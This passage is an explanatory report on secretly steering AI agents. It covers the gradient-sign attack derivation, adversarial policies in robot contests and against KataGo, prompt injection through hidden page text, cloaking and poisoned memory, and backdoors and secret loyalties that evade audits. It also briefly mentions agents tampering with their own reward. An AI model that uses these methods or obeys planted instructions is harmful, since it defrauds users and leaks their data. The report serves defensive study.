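# Adversarial attacks, data poisoning, reward tampering and manipulated human feedback: four ways to influence an AI agent in secret

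## Four ways to influence an AI agent in secret

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. It may book travel, answer a company's email, write software or buy goods. It deals with website operators, sellers and others whose interests differ from the principal's, and some of them have reason to change its behaviour. Covert influence is a change in an agent's behaviour that serves an outsider and stays hidden from the principal. An outsider can cause this by planting misleading inputs, poisoning the data the agent learns from, altering the reward that scores its behaviour in training, or corrupting the human judgments that shape it.

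A user asks a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. One seller offers it at $425 and another at $450, and the agent buys it at $450. Because the order meets the instruction, the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses these prices to describe an agent whose operating company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The same purchase could also happen if the operator is honest but the more expensive seller has interfered with the agent from outside.

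### How training produces an agent's behaviour

Computer scientists describe an agent as working in a loop in which it observes its surroundings, takes an action that changes them, and observes the result. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. In an agent built on a large language model, most observations and actions are text. Software passes the user's request and some web pages to the model, the model writes a next step such as a search or a click, and the software carries out that step and adds the result to what the model reads next. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace many weaknesses of such systems to the fact that instructions and data share one channel. A sentence on a seller's web page therefore reaches the model in the same form as the user's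 request.

Developers train such an agent's policy rather than writing it by hand. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model is fluent but has no particular tendency to do what users ask. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

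Sometimes a program can do most of the scoring. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, used a reward of this kind to train agents to resist manipulation. Each of their training cases has a correct option, worked out in advance from the user's constraints and the honest evidence alone. The reward is

R = −1 + (2 − η)D + ηF

where D is 1 if the agent picks the correct option and 0 if it does not. F runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the honest evidence supports the agent's stated reasons, as rated by a second language model. The weight η, set at 0.5, fixes how much the reasons count. A correct choice with fully supported reasons therefore scores 1, a correct choice with unsupported reasons scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores between −1 and −0.5. The agent answers each case several times. Training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard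 deviation, then makes the answers that come out positive more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the shopping task. Two pick the $425 seller for well-supported reasons and score 1, and two pick the $450 seller for unsupported reasons and score −1. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the formula requires, leaves these scores unchanged, so training favours the $425 seller. Now suppose an outsider changes one entry in the answer key to list the $450 seller as correct, without touching the agent's code or anything the agent reads. The $425 answers then score −0.5 and the $450 answers score 0.5. The credit for good reasons has halved the gap, but dividing by the standard deviation restores it, so training favours the $450 seller as strongly as it previously favoured the $425 one.

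For many tasks no such answer key exists, because no formula can measure whether an email is tactful or a summary is useful. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the better one, the developer trains a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model scores the agent's answers in place of people. In one variant, another AI model compares the answers.

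### The four routes

The simplest way to sort attacks is by what the attacker touches.

The more expensive seller can change what the agent sees without changing the agent itself. It might put false claims on a product page, or add a line of hidden text addressed to shopping agents. An input crafted for this purpose is called an adversarial input, and if it consists of planted written instructions, it is called a prompt injection. The attacker needs only some control over a document or web page that the agent will read while it runs. When Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a financial adviser, made-up endorsements and urgent wording changed the model's recommendations, even though it had access to the users' real constraints.

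Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The seller might post flattering pages across the web, hoping a developer collects them for pretraining, or have an accomplice slip examples into the fine-tuning set. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Anyone can post text that a pretraining crawl may pick up, but the attacker can't control whether it survives the developer's filters. Fine-tuning data mostly stays inside the company, so reaching it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass them.

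An attacker can also target the score itself, as in the example of the altered answer key. In reward poisoning, an outsider alters the reward values that a learning agent receives. Reward tampering is the broader term for any interference with the reward function or its inputs, including by the agent itself.

The seller's last option is to manipulate the human feedback used in RLHF, by bribing annotators or applying to become one. If the developer also trains on users' ratings, the seller doesn't need to do either. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a deployed model into giving the answers they want and then give it a thumbs-up, which could gradually shift its behaviour without any break-in at the company. An outsider could also corrupt the feedback by finding a way to mislead honest raters.

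These categories overlap, most obviously for false ratings. A false preference label is both a corrupt human judgment and bad training data, since the reward model learns from it. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on RLHF as data poisoning, as do Banerjee and Aarne, which makes sense for someone whose job is to guard datasets. In this report, false ratings count as manipulated feedback, whether a dishonest annotator enters them or an intruder edits them afterwards, and data poisoning means planting or altering the other examples used in training. This distinction is useful because a rating is supposed to record what a person thought, so the natural way to check ratings is to check the people who give them, such as by comparing one annotator's ratings with another's.

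Some other attacks do not follow exactly one of the four routes. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the attacker has to plant it during training and then show the agent the trigger at run time. It counts as data poisoning if the attacker plants it through training examples. Replacing a finished model with a poisoned copy uses none of the four routes. Banerjee and Aarne take this threat seriously. The defence they find most promising is the use of checksums and signatures, a familiar method from computer security that reveals whether a file has changed.

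*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) was an early attempt to list such routes. It classifies five ways a system that pursues a measurable target can fail because other agents share its environment. The list covers more than secret influence, since two of the failure modes, accidental steering and coordination failure, need no attacker. The other three are adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option.

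Adversarial optimisation exploits the gap between what a system measures and what its owner cares about. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim wants a high value of x but sees only a noisy reading of it, and the noise grows with another quantity, y. An opponent who can see y steers the victim towards cases where y is large. The victim then picks the highest reading, which is likely to be a large overestimate. A seller could do something similar without faking any reviews, by listing dozens of near-identical products with a handful of reviews each. The best-rated product will owe much of its high rating to luck.

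Input spoofing puts manufactured evidence into the victim's training data. Filtering hides true evidence, which Manheim notes can work where fabrication is impossible. In goal co-option, the opponent controls a computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite the reward function or the labels. Manheim also counts interception of the victim's output as goal co-option, but interception fits the four routes badly. If the agent orders at $425 and an intruder changes the order on its way out, the user loses $25 even though the agent's own choice was sound. The list has no separate category for human judges, and gives false reviews as an example of input spoofing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) later set out a taxonomy of threats to whole networks of agents, including secret collusion and coordinated attacks whose individual steps look innocent.

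### What makes influence secret

Much outside influence is legitimate. Sellers advertise, and a good shopping agent should respond to a genuine discount. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a way to distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" and bars it from taking a material benefit from a third party through its position. The principal may consent to such a benefit, but the consent is valid only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment.

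*Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) distinguishes an agent's duties of loyalty from duties of performance, such as competence and staying within one's authority. In its example, a racehorse's owner hires a jockey for $500, and a gambler who has bet on the horse secretly promises the jockey another $5,000 for a win. The horse wins, as the owner wanted, but the jockey has still breached the duty of loyalty. The promise might lead the jockey to drive the horse harder than the owner would like, with other races coming up. Only the owner can weigh that risk, which requires knowing about the promise.

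Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as a legal agent. A program does not agree to serve anyone and is not deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. The disclosure test still applies, but it must depend on what the principal knows. Under the Restatement, an agent must disclose a side payment that it knows or ought to know about. An AI agent with poisoned training data may have nothing to report, because the interference took place before it was running and left no record that it can read. A $450 purchase involves covert influence if a hidden line on the seller's page tipped the choice without the user's knowledge, but not if the user agreed to see sponsored offers first and understood what that meant.

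Huang and colleagues propose a test called decision integrity, which is easier to apply in an experiment. An agent passes if it chooses the option that the authorised evidence supports, whatever else appears in the text it reads. The $450 purchase fails this test. The test would not detect the digital equivalent of the jockey, an agent with a planted preference for a seller who happens to be the cheapest this week, because that agent makes the right choice until the prices change.

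### What attackers want and what they know

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by whether they disrupt a system's availability, corrupt its output, extract private information or enable misuse. Misuse mostly concerns users who persuade a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. This isn't covert influence on the user, because the user is the attacker. Extracting private information is covert influence when the attacker gets the agent to hand over its principal's secrets.

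The least subtle aim is general damage, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. The shopping agent misreads prices or abandons orders, and ordinary performance tests are likely to reveal the problem. The seller gains more from one chosen behaviour, such as a preference for the seller's offers. If the agent always has this preference, a tester who repeats the right question will find it. A backdoor avoids this detection because the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears, perhaps a particular phrase in a product listing.

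A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance one party's interests while appearing to work normally. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) classifies these loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. (The paper uses "principal" for the hidden beneficiary, the reverse of the usage here.) A narrow loyalty, with one trigger and one fixed action, is hard to tell from a backdoor. A broad one would lead the shopping agent to favour the seller by whatever means each task offered, such as ranking its products higher in a search or drafting a weak complaint about its late delivery. Whether current methods can produce broad loyalties is an open question, but according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties that audits of a model's outward behaviour fail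 to detect.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but white-box tests are useful for measuring how a system holds up in the worst case, including against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the system's defences.

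The seller with the higher price would normally start with only black-box access to the agent. It can edit its product page, send a copy of the shopping agent to buy the item, see which offer the agent picks, and edit the page again. If the agent runs on a model whose parameters are public, the seller can also download the model and study it, although the operator's surrounding software may still be unknown. Neither method lets the seller change the operator's copy of the model, but an attack through the agent's inputs doesn't require that.

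## Adversarial attacks: steering an agent through what it observes

A seller that can rewrite its own product page but can't tamper with the agent has to search for a page that leads the agent to the $450 offer and still looks ordinary to anyone who checks. Computer scientists worked on this kind of problem early in image recognition, where "looks ordinary" can be defined exactly. A digital image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and the attacker may change each number by at most a small amount, ε. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the change that most increases a chosen objective, such as the model's error or the score of an answer the attacker prefers.

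### Why small changes add up

The search is easiest when the model's score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the shopping agent takes n measurements of the two offers, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where s is the lead of the $450 seller over the $425 seller. The agent buys at $450 if s is positive. If the attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each measurement, the score becomes

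s(x + δ) = s(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Each added term depends on only one of the changes, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where the weight wᵢ is positive, the best choice is the largest permitted increase, +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is the largest permitted decrease, −ε. Both cases fit one formula,

δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ)

and each term then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the score. If the weights have an average size of m, the total gain is εmn. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the gain grows in proportion to their number.

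Suppose the agent takes 1,000 measurements, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the cheaper seller leads by 4 points, so s = −4. Raising every measurement with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 moves the score by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points, which puts the $450 seller ahead by 6. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the changes would mostly cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.3 points, so the agent's owner would not discover the weakness by testing with ordinary noise.

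A neural network isn't linear, but close to any particular input its slope gives an approximation that is. Training already relies on such slopes. A procedure called backpropagation computes how the network's error, J, would change with each of its parameters, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The attacker runs the same procedure for the inputs instead and adjusts them to increase the error. With the slopes in place of the weights, the best change is

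δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where ∇ₓJ, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each input. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the error relative to that answer and steps in the opposite direction, so that the error falls.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models, a behaviour designers favour because it makes networks easier to train.

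Later evidence counts against that explanation. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. If near-linearity were the cause, a picture and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the function bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The finding doesn't count against the method, because the function can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many edges.

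### From pictures to agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the gradient-sign step to agents that had learned to play four Atari games. Unlike a picture of a digit, a moment in a game has no correct label for the attacker to push against, so they assumed that a well-trained agent's preferred action was the right one. They then computed the change to the screen that would push the agent away from that action.

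These agents saw the last four screens at a resolution of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by 0.001 was often enough to cut an agent's score by half or more. The derivation above suggests that this works because tiny changes can add up over 28,224 inputs. The attack would be hard to carry out in practice. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered screen as a file would round the change away. An attacker would have to get into the agent's software and alter the numbers after this rounding.

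The researchers also tried a limit that allowed large changes to a few pixels. Against an agent playing Pong, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. For the same total amount of change, these attacks did the most damage.

To test an attacker with less knowledge, Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained a second agent on the same game, used its gradient to compute changes to the screen, and showed the altered screens to the first agent. The attack was weaker, and weaker still when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but it still lowered the score significantly in most games. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) also found that very small changes easily fooled agents. The attacks in the Atari experiments made agents lose points, which is closer to sabotage than to steering an agent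 towards the attacker's own goal.

### Opponents that change only their own behaviour

Few outsiders can edit what an agent's camera records. A pedestrian, for example, can't add noise to a self-driving car's camera images, but can choose where to stand. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an attacker could succeed just by choosing how to act where the agent can observe it.

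The researchers used simulated contests between two robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims, the robots under attack, had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. This method, called self-play, should in theory prepare them for whatever an opponent might do. The researchers froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it. A frozen victim is effectively part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find its weaknesses without knowing its parameters. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, under 3% of the number the victims had trained for. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

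The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Although it never learned to block, it won 86% of its contests, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To test whether seeing the blocker caused this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. Without the real view, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of contests. So the adversarial blocker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

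Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this contest, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result. The method had mixed results in a sumo contest where a robot loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and it beat one victim 88% of the time but did worse than normal opponents against two others. It did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues point out that a four-legged opponent's joints supply 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which fits the idea that more inputs leave more room for attack. But four-legged bodies are also harder to topple, so the comparison can't show whether the number of inputs made the difference.

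Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first one had, but it did so by lying where the runner would trip over it, physically obstructing the runner rather than confusing it by how it looked.

### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were only moderately skilled, and a stronger agent might have fewer weaknesses. The board game Go provided a way to test this, because its best programs play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest program freely available at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. "Visits" count the positions it examines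 for each move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters, which is called gray-box access. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would.

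Their first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

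They repeated the attack on the repaired program, and the second adversary found a deeper flaw. This adversary lures KataGo into building a group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An owner who relied on that estimate to supervise the program would learn of the problem too late to act.

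The second adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, although it beats a program that beats professionals. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

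KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The new networks learned to beat the original adversary, which at one point won none of 50 games against them. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

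Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three more thorough repairs. The first was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions, whose share of the games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the latest KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might fail to detect that a long chain of stones closes into a ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

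The table gives the win rates of adversaries that used the ring attack. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same network, searching much harder | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
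| KataGo, December 2023, with more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program using a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it still loses most games at 10 million visits, when each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network also did less well against more search. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, gives its win rate at 65,536 visits as 27%. Another adversary exploited a weakness in the same network that was unrelated to rings. It got the network to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it did less well when KataGo searched more.

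The vision transformer's failure rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that would try something as odd as the ring attack, so it can keep a faulty rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe. The nine rounds of training support a similar reading. After each round, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against, but it didn't apply what it had learned to rings of another size or with other stones inside them, which a human beginner would do easily.

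The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power, and finding the attacks used 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that practice on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

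### Instructions planted in text

Much like the fallen blocker, a seller on the web can influence the shopping agent only through its own appearance and behaviour. It can't edit the user's request or a rival's page. A language-model agent reads words, which can't be shifted by small amounts such as 0.01, but the attacker may not need gradients because it can write down what it wants the agent to do.

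This works because the model receives the page and the user's request in the same input. Markers may show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's structure stops it from treating words in the page as an instruction. Training makes the model likely to follow the user rather than the page, but a well-chosen passage can make that less likely. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

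The agent also cannot disregard every instruction it finds in a document. A user might ask it to return a faulty kettle by following the steps on the seller's website. To tell a legitimate step from an attack, the agent has to judge from context what the user would want.

Prompt injection is more serious when the agent has powers that the attacker lacks. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. An agent that reads strangers' emails, has access to private files and can send messages has everything an attacker needs to steal the files. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a case in which a single email caused Microsoft's M365 Copilot to send all the confidential material in its context to a destination the attacker controlled.

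A faked click can set off an agent, just as planted words can. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the assistant didn't check that the click came from the user. Any other extension in the same browser could fake one and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this happened silently. The attacker needed more access than a web page provides, since the user first had to install the malicious extension.

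### Pages that look different to people and agents

A planted instruction does the seller little good if the user sees it. A web page has many places to hide one, because a browser shows people only part of what the page contains. The code can include comments, labels for screen-reading software, and text that is invisible because it matches the background or sits beyond the edge of the screen. An agent that reads the code takes in all of it. Verma and Yadav measured the effect in 2025 with 280 web pages. According to Franklin and colleagues, instructions hidden in the code changed the models' summaries of the pages in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

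Attackers can also hide instructions outside the code, in fonts, documents, images and sound. A doctored font can display one letter where the file contains another, so people and agents read different sentences. Keuper showed in 2025 that scientists could sharply improve a language model's recommendation on a manuscript by adding tiny or white-on-white text to it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made numerical changes to pictures and sound recordings that were so small people would hardly notice them. When a user asked a harmless question about an altered picture or recording, the model followed an instruction encoded in the changes.

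A website can also send different pages to different visitors. Its server uses signs such as the browser's settings, the network address and the way the visitor moves around the site to estimate whether the visitor is a person or an agent. It then sends agents a page that looks the same as the one people see but contains planted instructions. Security researchers call this cloaking. It is especially useful for covert influence because a suspicious user who opens the same address will find nothing wrong. Franklin and colleagues note that requiring agents to identify themselves to websites would also help malicious websites detect them.

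Some planted text contains no instruction, so an attacker doesn't need to hide it, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents checked factual claims using search results that the researchers had poisoned. One false claim was about which abortion methods New Zealand's 2020 law allows. The planted result imitated the style of a news agency and cited unnamed legal reviews to support the claim.

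Claude 3.5 noticed oddities in the results and fell back on what it had learned in training. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated the planted material as authoritative. DeepSeek-V3 seemed uncertain about the material but kept following its references, and wasted the most steps. The researchers concluded that how far an agent went into the trap depended mainly on how readily it followed references, regardless of whether it doubted the content. All four are older models. Even Claude 3.5's response would be of limited help to a shopping agent, which can't know today's prices from its training.

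### Entries that act again and again

A hidden line on a product page affects the agent only while the agent is reading that page. The attacker gains much more if the text enters a data store that the agent consults repeatedly.

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look things up in a collection of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, before they answer. The software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, finds the passages closest to the question, and adds them to the model's input. An attacker can write a passage that will be close to the questions they want to influence and that will sway the model's answer. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which a handful of such documents in a large collection reliably changed the answers to the chosen questions. The attacker might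 upload these documents to a shared folder or publish them on a website that the collection copies.

Agents may also keep notes on past conversations and on their users' preferences. Suppose a product page gets the shopping agent to record that its user prefers the $450 seller. The seller can then remove the planted text, and the agent will keep applying the false preference. If it makes one such purchase a week and overpays by $25 each time, the user loses $1,300 in a year. Someone who inspects the agent's reasoning will see it following the user's wishes as recorded in its notes.

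In 2024, Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger phrase that moves any question containing it close to such poisoned entries, so that the agent retrieves them whenever the phrase appears and hardly ever otherwise. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with only a small fraction of the memory poisoned, and normal behaviour barely changed. It resembles a backdoor, but the attacker plants it in the agent's memory rather than its training. Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker doesn't need access to the memory, because a series of carefully written conversations can cause the agent to store the harmful records itself.

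Franklin and colleagues call the corruption of a document collection "inference-time data poisoning". As with poisoned training data, the effect lasts across sessions and can reach other users. But the model's parameters don't change, and deleting the false entry ends the attack, so a poisoned memory counts as an adversarial input here.

### Six kinds of agent trap

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content, in a web page or other digital resource, designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. They sort traps into six categories by the part of the agent's operation that each trap attacks. The right-hand column of the table shows how each category applies to the shopping agent.

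| Category | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Text on the product page that only agents can read |
| Semantic manipulation | How the agent reasons | Visible wording that presents the $450 offer as the standard choice |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A false note about the user's preferences |
| Behavioural control | What the agent does | An instruction to send the user's details to the seller |
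| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false report of a shortage that sets off a buying rush |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person who supervises | An order summary that leaves out the cheaper offer |

One attack can fall into several categories. For example, a hidden instruction for the agent to write a false note counts as content injection because of its method and as a cognitive-state trap because of its effect.

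The evidence is uneven. The survey describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, although Matija Franklin has said that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports. Much of the survey's support for systemic traps comes from analogies, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated traders reacted to one another's sales. It also cites a direct demonstration by Gu and colleagues, who placed an altered image in one agent's memory and watched it spread through pairwise conversations until nearly every agent in a large population misbehaved. For human-in-the-loop traps, which target the agent's supervisor, the main example is an incident report showing that hidden text can lead summarising tools to repeat the steps for installing ransomware as if they would fix a technical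 problem.

There is much more data on behavioural control, but the results vary widely. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Franklin and colleagues report three results from 2025: rates above 80% for attacks by Shapira and colleagues on five web-browsing agents, up to 93% for fake notifications on a simulated phone, and an average of around 20% for attempts by Alizadeh and colleagues to extract personal data from agents doing banking tasks.

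Part of the difference may lie in how well the planted text fits the task. Shapira and colleagues wrote their instructions to look like useful guidance for the task, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues used fairly simple messages marked as important. How success is defined also matters. In a test called WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues, simple planted instructions diverted agents at least partly in up to 86% of scenarios, but agents carried out the attacker's whole plan far less often. Partial diversion can be enough for a seller who needs only one wrong click, but a thief may succeed only if the agent finds a password, opens an email and sends it off.

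A success rate also needs a baseline, since agents make mistakes even when no one attacks them. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test for agents that work on computer-security challenges, runs the same challenge with and without a trap and keeps the correct solution the same. If the agent behaves differently in the two versions, the trap is the likely cause. The test describes each of its 14 traps in a standard form, including where the trap appears and how the agent could perceive it. A separate check confirms that the trap reached its intended place. Without this check, a harmless result could mean that the agent never saw the planted text.

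### What the attacker needs

An attacker who works through inputs has to place something where the agent will observe it. This is easy for a seller with a product page or anyone who can email the agent. Agents with more connections give outsiders more ways to reach them. The test agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which researchers attacked in a live laboratory, had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. A company's internal documents are harder to reach, and the numbers inside an agent's vision software, which the Atari attacks altered, are harder still.

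The attacker must also know something about the agent or be able to make many attempts. The gradient-sign step requires the model's parameters, or a similar model to practise on. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did not need the victim's parameters, but they played for 20 million time steps against a victim that never changed. The Go expert needed only records of games played by someone else's adversary. Planted instructions require the least, since a seller can write one in plain language and see whether the agent buys.

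An attacker can make up for a low success rate by repeating the attack. If an attack works one time in five and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Attempts on the same model with the same text aren't independent, so an attacker would do better to vary the text. Failed attempts are also risky, because an agent that recognises a planted instruction may report it to the user. A seller can avoid that risk by rehearsing on its own copy of the agent.

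These attacks don't require access to the agent's training, so they are the easiest route for most outsiders. But they work only if the attacker's text or images are present when the agent acts. The owner can record everything the agent reads and search it afterwards. Cloaking doesn't defeat this, because the record contains the page the agent received rather than the clean one the website shows to people.

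## Defences against adversarial inputs

A record of what the shopping agent read can help explain a bad purchase, but only after the user has paid. To prevent the purchase, the owner needs a defence that works while the agent is reading, or one that the developer built into the agent beforehand. Researchers first studied such defences on images, where they could define the problem precisely by limiting the size of each change.

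### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for parameters, θ, that make a network's average error small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after an attacker has changed each training input in the most damaging way allowed. The developer's problem is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where x is a training input, y is its correct answer, J is the error and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the best small change δ, and the outer minimum is the developer's response.

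Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) approximated it by repeating the gradient-sign method in small steps and pulling the result back inside the limit after each one. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so using seven steps per example multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eight. They tested the method on small colour photographs, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 256. Under a 20-step attack, their network still classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly, while an ordinary network got almost none right. On unaltered photographs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

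Adversarial training takes less computation when each altered input is made with a single gradient-sign step, but the defence is less reliable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way and cut its error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such networks later proved vulnerable to attackers who take several steps.

Even the more compute-intensive version protects only against the kinds of change that the inner search covers. A network trained on tiny changes to every pixel has not been trained on large changes to a few pixels, such as the fake ball in Pong. Similarly, KataGo still had trouble with rings of an unfamiliar size after nine rounds of training. To protect a shopping agent, the inner search would have to cover every page a seller could write.

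### A proof for small changes

A better search might also find a change that the developer's search missed during adversarial training. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the outcome. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a widely used one. The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on all the copies, and returns the most common answer.

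Suppose the network gives answer A on a share pA of the noisy copies, and its next most common answer, B, on a share pB. Then no change with a length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

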